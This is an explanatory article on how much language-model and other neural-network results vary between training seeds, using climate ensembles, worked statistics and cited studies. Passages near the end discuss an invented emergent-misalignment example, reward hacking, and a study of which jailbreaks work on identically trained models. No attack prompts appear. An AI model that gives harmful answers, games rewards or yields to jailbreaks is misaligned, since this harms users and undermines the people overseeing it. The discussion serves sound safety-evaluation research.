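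The training data also included sentences for the models to copy, most of which favoured the main-clause rule. Most of the 80 six-layer runs scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, but some scored 0%. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the main-clause rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

### An average that describes no run

The average and variance of such results follow from those of the two groups. Let $p$ be the share of successful runs, with average score $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. Let $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ be the same quantities for the failed runs. Then

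$$\text{mean} = p\,\mu_S + (1-p)\,\mu_F$$

$$\text{variance} = p\,\sigma_S^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_F^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_S-\mu_F)^2$$

The first two terms of the variance come from differences within the groups, and the last comes from the gap between them. The successful group's mean is $(1-p)(\mu_S-\mu_F)$ above the overall mean, and the failed group's mean is $p(\mu_S-\mu_F)$ below it. Squaring these distances, weighting each by its group's share of the runs, and adding them gives the last term.

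Suppose that 70% of runs learn the correct rule and score 98% on average, while the others average 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. The mean is 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 2, or 69.2%. The variance is 4 + 0.21 × 96², or about 1,939, so the standard deviation is 44 points. No run scores near 69%, since even the closer group's average is 29 points away. The usual summary, 69 ± 44%, could lead readers to expect many scores around 50%, and its upper end is 113%, which is above the maximum possible score.

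Reporting the share of successes and the average of each group is more useful, although a small ensemble can miss the rarer group altogether.

This case can also have the same mean as a very different one. In the grammar experiment, three-layer models trained on the same data clustered around 70% because each applied the rules inconsistently. A recipe whose models are all right 70% of the time has the same mean as one that gives a perfect model 70% of the time, but a developer who will train only one model faces quite different risks with each.

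Forcing usually shifts all the members of a climate ensemble, whereas a larger model or better data mainly changes how many training runs fall into each group.

### Sudden jumps from gradual change

Developers usually plot one run per model size, so a gradual change in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose that, for the two groups in the example above, the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes. The last column shows how often a series with one run at each size would fail at every size smaller than the one in that row and succeed from there onwards.

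| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Only jump occurs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 22% |
| 4 | 70% | 69% | 26% |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | 11% |

About 65% of such series would show one clean jump, but the size at which it happened would vary. Each developer might conclude that the ability requires the size at which it appeared in their series. In another third, the ability would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

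Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of variety in their own runs when they plotted accuracy against network size, using the same seed number at every size. Accuracy rose steadily for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. A seed number has no special meaning across sizes, because a larger network needs different starting weights. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

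The one real threshold was at three layers. Networks with fewer layers had no highly successful runs, and at three layers a distinct group of successful runs suddenly appeared. The task therefore has a minimum network size, but it is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed. Training only one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

Larger models can look worse on average because fewer of their runs succeed, even when the successful runs score higher. On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider, while average accuracy among successful runs kept rising. As a hypothetical example, if failed runs score zero, and the share of successful runs falls from 80% to 50% while their average score rises from 80% to 90%, the overall average falls from 64% to 45%.

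### The Qwen experiment

These networks were tiny and the tasks artificial. To get closer to a real language model without full pretraining, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-weight model.

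With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, 10% was already enough for every run to reach at least about 25%.

Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so most of this split reflects whether a model gives a valid answer at all. The runs in the upper group had learned to choose one of the options, but only those clearly above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The models had this skill before the researchers removed it, so the experiment shows how models relearn a skill. Learning it for the first time during pretraining may go differently.

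The loss on the exam questions also formed separate groups (p < 0.001), including some among low-scoring runs with similar accuracy. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A developer who compared the runs by training loss would have had no reason to suspect that only some could answer multiple-choice questions.

### Five simulated years and eighty-one

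The ACE2.5 climate network of November 2026, introduced in the first section, shows the same problem in a practical system. It computes the weather one day at a time, using each result as the input for the next day. During extended pretraining, McGibbon and colleagues regularly tested networks from all four seeds on 5- and 81-year simulations from eight starting states.

Two of the four seeds developed the large 81-year errors that the five-year test missed. The five-year error had levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the 81-year error grew as pretraining continued, at a different time and by a different amount for each seed. An 81-year simulation takes almost 30,000 daily steps, compared with about 1,800 for five years, so small errors have far longer to build up.

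The long test was also stricter because it counted only the worst of the eight starting states, and some of the others caused no trouble. Short-range weather forecasts kept improving with more training, so the measure closest to what the network was learning showed no sign of trouble either.

McGibbon and colleagues responded by stopping pretraining after 40 passes and accepting weaker weather forecasts. They could do this because simulating 81 years takes little compute and the results can be compared with observations. Many uses of a language model have no equivalent test.

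### What training leaves open

Jordan's experiments link the two sets of findings. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much they really differed on five test sets.

| Test set | Standard deviation of real accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.034 |
| New photographs, collected in the same way | 0.071 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
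| Paintings, cartoons and other depictions | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

The networks were almost equally good at the kind of picture they had trained on, but the variance between them was more than 50 times as large on sketches. Training pushes every run towards the right answers on familiar inputs, which keeps their overall scores close together. Where the training data don't determine the answer, nothing makes the runs agree. Agreement on familiar tests is therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave on other kinds of input.

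A network's results on one unfamiliar test are also a poor predictor of its results on another. Results on sketches and on other depictions were weakly related, with an $R^2$ of 0.14, probably because both sets contain drawings. For every other pair of test sets, $R^2$ was below 0.01. A network that was unusually good with sketches was no better than the others with objects in odd positions, so no seed was better in general.

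Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce large differences between runs. The spread on sketches was a quarter of a point, compared with 17 points for the BERTs on swapped sentences. A likely reason is that recognising a sketch depends on many partial clues, so differences between runs mostly average out. Success on the swapped sentences depends on whether a model uses word order, and a model that ignores it gets nearly all of them wrong.

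Agreement between runs on an unfamiliar test doesn't show that they are right either. An ensemble of seeds can reveal a choice that the data leave to chance, but not an error that every run makes. All 100 BERTs failed on the passive sentences, and further runs would probably have failed too. ACE2.5 has a similar fault. When McGibbon and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let sea temperatures follow the observations, the network's warming trend for 1980 to 2019 dropped to about half the observed one. Land should still have warmed along with the ocean. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in the training data, like the two inputs of the small network above, and ACE2.5 had learned to link too much of the warming to carbon dioxide. Its predecessor, with a different design, had the same fault.

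## Does the variation persist in larger models and after further training?

The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights. Researchers have also repeated the pretraining of a few larger models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, and the scores still vary. On most standard tests, the standard deviation across runs is between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Averages over many tests vary less, but some narrower scores, such as those for grammar or extracting facts from documents, can vary much more. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add further random choices. A finished model's behaviour also varies from one answer to the next, which is easy to mistake for variation between models.

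### Ten models with 7 billion weights

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and 7 billion weights each. They used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order for all ten and varied only the starting weights.

The standard deviation between runs was usually well below the 95% confidence interval due to the limited number of test questions, which suggests that the seed matters little. But this comparison is lenient, because a 95% interval extends almost two standard errors to each side.

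Jordan's coin-flip reasoning gives a stricter one. If the runs make independent errors on $n$ questions and their average accuracy is $p$, luck can produce a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard deviation due to luck reaches its maximum only if every question is equally hard. A standard deviation above that maximum suggests that the runs really differ. The last column below shows the maximum for six of the tests.

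| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation of ten runs | Most that luck could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
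| MMLU, choosing the full answer | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The tests with the fewest questions vary most, and on the first four, luck could account for all of the variation. The variation on MMLU with letters exceeds the limit for luck, but with only ten runs, that could still be chance (p ≈ 0.07). There is better evidence of real differences between runs on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its standard deviation, averaged over all the checkpoints, was 0.87 points, and luck could explain at most 0.55, so the real differences must have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points or more.

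The two MMLU rows cover the same ten models and questions. When the models had to answer with a letter, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers gave higher scores and about a quarter of the spread. The spread was probably larger with letters because a guessing model may favour one letter, which affects many answers at once.

Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13B model for longer. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. Since they trained only one, the jump might come much earlier or later with another seed.

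One recommendation is to score models by the probabilities they assign to answers instead of counting right answers, because this makes the average score many times larger relative to its standard deviation. On HellaSwag, this ratio rises from 608 to 1,921. However, a model that guesses among four options gets an average probability of 0.25, and the trained models averaged only 0.283. If we count only the part of each score above chance, the ratio is about 390 for accuracy and 230 for probability, so the advantage on HellaSwag disappears. It remains on some other tests, including COPA.

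### Eight seeds at 1.3 billion weights

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports apparently much larger effects. Eight 1.3B models, trained with different seeds on 100 billion tokens each, differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. They differed by up to 3 points on a test of yes-or-no questions and by 1 to 3 points on most other tests. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, the scores differed by 8 and 9 points. The variation remained large when every run used the same data order and only the starting weights changed.

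These figures appear to be gaps between the best and worst runs, whereas Madaan and colleagues report standard deviations. With eight draws from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.85 standard deviations. A gap of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4, and gaps of 1 to 3 points to about 0.4 to 1.1. Converted this way, the results are in the same range as those for the 7B models, except on the two extraction tests, which have standard deviations of about 3 points. HellaSwag was among the most stable tests in both studies.

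Research on new architectures often relies on one run per design at about this scale, so a spread of this size matters. If a recipe has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, two runs of it will differ by 2 points or more about 31% of the time. Allen-Zhu therefore argues that many published improvements of around 2 points could be differences between seeds, and tests architectures on small artificial tasks instead.

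### A gain that held and one that changed sign

Even within one experiment, whether a finding holds across seeds can depend on the measure. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied a short warm-up in which a model trains on sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining on normal text. Earlier researchers had proposed that matching brackets teaches a model something about grammar.

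Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, but they repeated one comparison with three seeds. For each seed, they trained a 3B model on 21 billion tokens with the warm-up and another without it. Both models started from the same random weights, so the comparison is paired. They averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
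|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests, without warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change with warm-up | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar score, without warm-up | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change with warm-up | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The gain on the ten tests varies little between seeds. Even with only three seeds, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.1 points. The effect on grammar changes sign between seeds, so a team that had trained only with seed 3 could have reported that the warm-up improves grammar.

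In the grammar test, BLiMP, a model chooses the acceptable sentence from each of 67,000 pairs. With that many pairs, luck with individual questions could cause a standard deviation of at most 0.16 points. The scores of the models without the warm-up have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the models really did differ in how they judged these sentences. The differences were largest for certain constructions. On sentences with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", the warm-up lowered the score by 8.7 points with seed 1 and raised it by 3.9 with seed 2.

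BLiMP grammar scores also changed a great deal during training. In one longer pair of 3B runs, the models with and without the warm-up scored within 0.7 points of each other after 84 billion tokens. At the next evaluation, after 100 billion tokens, the model with the warm-up scored 64.4% and the one without it scored 79.9%, although the warm-up model averaged 1.6 points higher on the ten other tests. A second pair of runs would be needed to tell whether the drop is typical of the recipe or specific to this run.

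The average of the ten tests is stable partly because high and low results on individual tests mostly cancel. The individual tests varied more between the three seeds. On a test of elementary science, for example, the models without the warm-up scored 32.0%, 33.4% and 34.0%. The standard deviation of the average was 0.25 points, close to the 0.20 expected if the ten tests varied independently. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that any single ability is stable.

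### Twenty-five recipes with three seeds each

The closest counterpart to a collection of climate ensembles from different models is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It includes 1,050 models, trained on 25 different bodies of text at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination. All three runs finished training at the largest size, on about 100 billion tokens, but at the smaller sizes the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the training.

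This design lets researchers separate differences between recipes from differences between seeds, as Lehner and colleagues did for climate models. Each recipe's average covers only three runs, so the variance among the averages includes a third of the run-to-run variance, which researchers have to subtract.

Magnusson and colleagues report that, on most tests, the standard deviation between 1B runs reaches 2 points for some recipes. That figure probably overstates the usual variation, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise, and among 25 recipes some estimates are likely to be high by chance. If every recipe had a true standard deviation of 1 point, the largest of the 25 estimates would typically be about 1.9. Pooling the estimates across recipes would give a much better figure than any one of them.

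DataDecide tested whether small models can show which data will produce the best large model. Ranking the recipes by their 150M models gave the right order for about 80% of pairs at 1B, judged by the three-run averages. To rank two recipes reliably, the gap between them has to be large compared with the variation in both. If one recipe is truly better by 1 point and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the better recipe wins only 76% of the time. Some tests ranked the recipes well because seeds made little difference, as with MMLU, and others because the recipes differed widely, as with an easier set of school science questions.

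*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the DataDecide, Pythia and Delphi models as examples of models that differ only in their seed. It also compares pairs of similar-sized Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, but these differ in recipe, so their disagreements reflect both structural uncertainty and chance.

### Using one run's checkpoints instead of several seeds

One way to estimate noise with less compute is to measure how much a score fluctuates between the last checkpoints of a single run. In the last 30 checkpoints of one 1B-parameter run, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether these fluctuations could replace repeated training as an estimate of noise.

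Researchers trained ten 1B models that differed in starting weights and ten that differed in data order. For each model, they averaged each score over the last 20 checkpoints, which removes most of the fluctuation within the run, and calculated the standard deviation across each set of ten models. They divided every standard deviation by the average score on that test. Across the tests, fluctuation within a run accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from starting weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order (measured by $R^2$).

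They therefore define noise as the standard deviation of a run's scores over its last checkpoints, divided by their average, and signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average. For example, if models trained on different data score between 40% and 52%, and a typical run fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12/0.6, or 20. On tests with higher ratios, small models' scores were better at predicting which data would suit a larger model ($R^2$ of 0.63).

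The match between checkpoint noise and seed noise helps in deciding which tests to trust, but it doesn't mean that the two are the same size. The $R^2$ would also be high if seed noise were always twice as large as checkpoint noise. It is probably also higher because tests with few questions are noisy by both measures, and because dividing by the average score makes the noise look larger on tests where the models do badly.

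Fluctuation between checkpoints is a reasonable guide to ordinary noise in a test score, but it is unlikely to show whether another seed would have learned a different rule, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment.

Heineman and colleagues chose this measure because training large models with many seeds is too expensive. Their data include the final 30 checkpoints of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, but from only one run at each size. Single runs are common even for smaller models. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a method of distributed training on models with up to 551 million weights, uses one seed for each configuration and cites other recent studies that do the same.

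### Does the spread shrink as models grow?

The studies above used different data, tests and training lengths, so comparing them cannot show whether the variation persists in larger models. A fair comparison needs the same training recipe at two sizes, with repeated runs at both. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training text, includes a small comparison of this kind. For each of two text sources, the researchers trained models at two sizes, with three seeds per size, and averaged the scores on a set of tests.

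| | 1.34B | 3.33B |
|---|---|---|
| Three training seeds, first source | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Three training seeds, second source | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Three random selections of documents, second source | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The numbers are standard deviations in percentage points. In the first two rows, the larger models vary much less than the smaller ones. If size made no difference and all the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur about once in 500 tries. The difference also fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models become more alike late in training.

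The last row complicates this. The researchers kept the training seed the same but changed the random number that determines which documents enter the training data. At 3.33B, this changed the scores about five times as much as changing the training seed did, and more than it had at 1.34B. This counts as run-to-run variation if the recipe says only to draw documents at random from a large pool, and in that sense the larger model's score had not become more stable. If the recipe specifies the exact documents, a new selection is a new recipe. Each number comes from only three runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

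The evidence that variation between runs shrinks is strongest for overall test averages and next-token predictions, though researchers have compared only models of modest size. The 3B grammar results show no sign that variation shrinks in the same way on narrower measures.

### Variation between answers

Even a model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Repeating a test can therefore change the score without any retraining.

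*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, and scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tests. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the largest are more likely to be gaps between the best and worst scores. One test, from the American AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points.

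To separate the two kinds of variation, let $r_j$ be the probability that model $j$ behaves in some way, such as giving a harmful answer. If a researcher collects $K$ answers from each model, the share $\hat r_j$ that shows the behaviour has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[r(1-r)]}{K}$$

The first term comes from differences between the trained models and the second from differences between answers. More answers shrink only the second.

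Suppose a team is studying emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The team fine-tunes the same model five times on insecure computer code, changing only the seed, and asks each version 200 unrelated questions. In this invented example, the five versions give 4, 6, 5, 62 and 3 harmful answers. The average rate of harmful answers is 8%, with a standard deviation between versions of 12.9 points. Random variation between answers accounts for a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 2% of the variance, so almost all of the spread comes from differences between the training runs.

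A team that had fine-tuned only the first version could ask it 10,000 questions and estimate its rate of harmful answers at 2%, accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The team could not tell from this estimate that the recipe's average rate is four times as high, or that one version in five gives harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The same arithmetic applies to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in training without really doing the task.

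### Repeated fine-tuning and safety

In real fine-tuning, too, the seed can matter more than the usual error bars suggest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied fine-tuning for a language with little training text. It found that variation between training runs was about twice the error from the limited number of test questions, even though the model's most probable token was always used, which removes the randomness between answers.

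Reinforcement learning could amplify differences between runs, because each model trains partly on its own answers. Two runs that begin to answer differently will therefore learn from different text. Allen-Zhu points out that after this kind of training it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the pretraining, the reinforcement learning, the architecture or chance.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which jailbreaks worked on models from repeated pretraining and post-training runs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. The researchers took DataDecide's three 1B models for one recipe and post-trained each with four seeds, which gave twelve models. Two models from the same pretraining run had more similar weaknesses than two from different runs, so post-training did not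 erase the differences left by pretraining.

The researchers also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed, on their own hardware and software. The resulting models were only slightly more similar to those from the original run than models from a different seed were. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.83 for pairs of the released pretraining runs, and above 0.83 for all three pairs that shared a seed. Retraining Pythia-160M with the same seed on different hardware also produced what was effectively a different model. In both cases, the new hardware or software could have slightly altered the training recipe as well as the rounding.

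A developer who repeats only the post-training will therefore miss some of the variation in safety among models trained with the same recipe. If the developer retrains a model from scratch, even with the same seed, testing it only with the jailbreaks that worked on the old model will miss some of the new model's weaknesses.

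## How many runs are enough?

Most repeated trainings of larger models used three to ten runs. Whether that is enough depends on the question. A few runs can estimate an average well, but estimating the spread takes more, and even dozens can miss a rare outcome.

### Ensemble size in climate science

Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck (2020), in *How large does a large ensemble need to be?*, used 200 runs of one climate model to test how well smaller ensembles would have done. Their method has five steps:

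1. Decide what to measure: a forced response, the internal variability, or a change in that variability.
2. Choose the largest acceptable error.
3. Draw many random subsets of each size, from a large ensemble or from segments of a long control run, and measure their errors against the full set.
4. Take the smallest size with an acceptable error.
5. Trust the answer only if it is below half the number of available runs.

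The last step is necessary because large subsets share most of their members with the full ensemble, so they agree with it automatically. By this rule, researchers could use the 25 MultiBERTs to show that 12 runs are enough for some purpose, but not that 20 are.

| Quantity | Members for ±15% | For ±10% | For ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming trend, 1920 to 2005 | 5 | 10 | at least 25 |
| Global cooling after the 1883 Krakatoa eruption | over 50 | about 100 | probably over 150 |
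| Strength of El Niño variability | 5 | 10 | nearly 50 |
| Change in the variability of Arctic sea ice | 50 | over 50 | over 50 |

These sizes come from a strict test, which required practically all of the random subsets to fall within the margin. The warming trend needs few members because it is large compared with internal variability. The forced trend was 0.65 K, and single runs gave between 0.4 and a little over 0.8 K. The Krakatoa eruption cooled the model by only 0.34 K, and some single runs warmed afterward. A very small ensemble can show sea ice variability falling when it is really rising.

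El Niño variability appears as easy to measure as the warming trend only because each climate ensemble member supplied a century of data. A training run supplies one final score, so measuring the spread between runs takes many more of them.

Deser and colleagues say that 10 to 100 members are usually needed. They also note that a fixed computing budget forces a choice between more members and longer runs. The same budget might allow 100 members that run to 2040 or 50 that run to 2100.

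### Averages and spreads

For training runs whose scores follow a bell curve, standard formulas give both answers. If $n$ runs have an average $\bar x$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% intervals for the recipe's true average $\mu$ and true standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$\bar x - \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n} < \mu < \bar x + \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} < \sigma < s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

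The factor $t$ is close to 2 for large ensembles but 4.3 for three runs, because $s$ is very uncertain with so few runs. The two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table gives the results as multiples of $s$.

| Runs | Margin of error of the average | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
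| 10 | ±0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 25 | ±0.41 | 0.78 to 1.4 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

With three runs, the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Comparing the spreads of two recipes takes even more runs, as with the sea ice. If one recipe's standard deviation is twice the other's, a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires about 23 runs of each recipe, or about 65 of each if it is only 50% larger.

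### Three seeds of a Greek-language model

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the August 2026 study of fine-tuning for Greek, first compared training data and recipes using one run of each. It then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-weight Qwen model with three seeds.

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
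| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

They then estimated how many runs they would have needed. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a 90% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference $\Delta$ must be another 1.28 standard errors larger. Setting $\Delta = 3.24\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

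$$n \approx 21\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, this gives about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

Even these estimates are uncertain because they depend on the measured $\sigma$. At the lower end of its interval, three runs per recipe would be enough for the 6.3-point effect, while at the upper end about 400 would be needed. The scores may also not follow a bell curve. Two are close together and one is far below, so the researchers suspect that the recipe occasionally fails, perhaps in one run out of three. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

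Other behaviours varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The Greek share was so steady partly because it could not exceed 100%. Three runs are also too few to prove that the length is stable, since its standard deviation was about 11 words but the true value could be as high as 67. They are still enough to show that the reasoning became much shorter, because the original model typically used about 1,000 words.

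### Comparing two recipes

Three seeds per recipe is a common choice, and more than is usual for large models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most comparisons of models with up to 3.1 billion weights and called such repetition "uncommon" at this scale. One run failed, leaving two seeds in that setting.

With three runs of each recipe, one popular test can never give a significant result. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the runs by score and asks how often chance alone would separate the two recipes at least as clearly. If the recipes are equally good, every way of assigning three of the six ranks to the first recipe is equally likely, and there are 20 ways. The clearest possible result is that one recipe takes the top three places. This can happen in two ways, since either recipe could be the winner, so the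 smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10$$

With four runs of each recipe the minimum is 0.029, and with five it is 0.008.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small code model with an old and a new training method, using three seeds for each, and measured what share of broken programs it repaired. The worst run of the new method repaired 18.3%, and the best run of the old one repaired 13.9%. The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of exactly 0.10, while Welch's t-test, which takes the size of the gap into account, gave 0.004.

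The t-test is more sensitive because it assumes the results follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that assumption. If 30% of a recipe's runs fail, three runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and when they do, the measured spread will be far too small.

An experiment can have enough runs for a significant result to be possible but too few to make one likely. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with four others by their worst-case results. In simulations where the other methods' results were 1.5 times as bad, a Mann–Whitney test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. In the actual experiment, the test found no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen the new method differed significantly from every other method (p < 0.002).

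Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts the number of pairs needed to a quarter. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both versions with the same seeds and data splits, but still treats three seeds as too few to establish an improvement of one or two points. Using the same seed may also help little if the recipes differ from the first step, because training amplifies small differences. Pairing is most promising when one model is built from the other.

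With five pairs, the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. For this reason, *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) uses a paired t-test for its five seeds.

Another mistake is to count test questions as if they were training runs. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested three pairs of runs on 128 tasks each. Treating the results as 384 independent comparisons suggested that the smallest detectable difference was about 7 points. Counting each pair of runs once raised it to between 8 and 36 points, depending on the comparison. The Multi-Bootstrap avoids this mistake by resampling seeds and questions separately.

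Repeating a recipe exactly also answers only a narrow question. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard argues that researchers should vary other settings as well as the seed when testing whether one architecture is generally better than another, because otherwise the runs represent only a small part of what each architecture can do. The Greek-language study supports this approach. The only accuracy result that held up in that study was a 6.9-point difference due to an extra training phase, found by comparing 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

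### Which stage to repeat

When training has several stages, a developer also has to decide which of them to repeat. Let $B$ be the variance between pretraining runs and $W$ the variance between post-training runs that start from the same pretrained model. With $b$ pretraining runs and $s$ post-training runs from each, the average score has variance

$$\frac{B}{b} + \frac{W}{bs}$$

Extra post-training runs reduce only the error that comes from post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the standard error of a recipe's average jailbreak rate was 2.93 points with one pretraining run and four post-training seeds. It was only 2.43 points with two pretraining runs and one post-training seed each, even though that design produced half as many finished models.

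These two figures imply that $B$ is about 7.5 and $W$ about 4.3. With a single pretraining run, the standard error could not fall below √7.5, or 2.7 points, no matter how many times the developer repeated post-training. Reducing it to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs. Comparing one finished model per recipe put two recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time.

### Rare outcomes

If an outcome occurs in a share $p$ of runs, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. No bell curve is involved.

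| Chance per run | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 10 | Missed by 25 | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 78% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every run succeeds. If ten runs all succeed, the limit is 26% at 95% confidence, because a failure rate of 26% would produce ten successes about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A two-sided interval would extend to 31%. For a larger number of runs $n$, the one-sided limit is roughly $3/n$. Even after 25 straight successes, the failure rate could still be about 11%.

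A few failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Two of the training runs for the ten largest PolyPythias models failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%. At the lower end, ten runs would produce two or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end they would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 runs.

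A rare outcome can also dominate an average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a partly finished OLMo model by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether its answers were right. In one experiment, they trained it 16 times on stored answers from an earlier checkpoint. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but 4.2 of those points came from a single run that reached 80%. If one run in 16 improves this much, a team that trained three models would miss it 82% of the time and conclude that random rewards do almost nothing.

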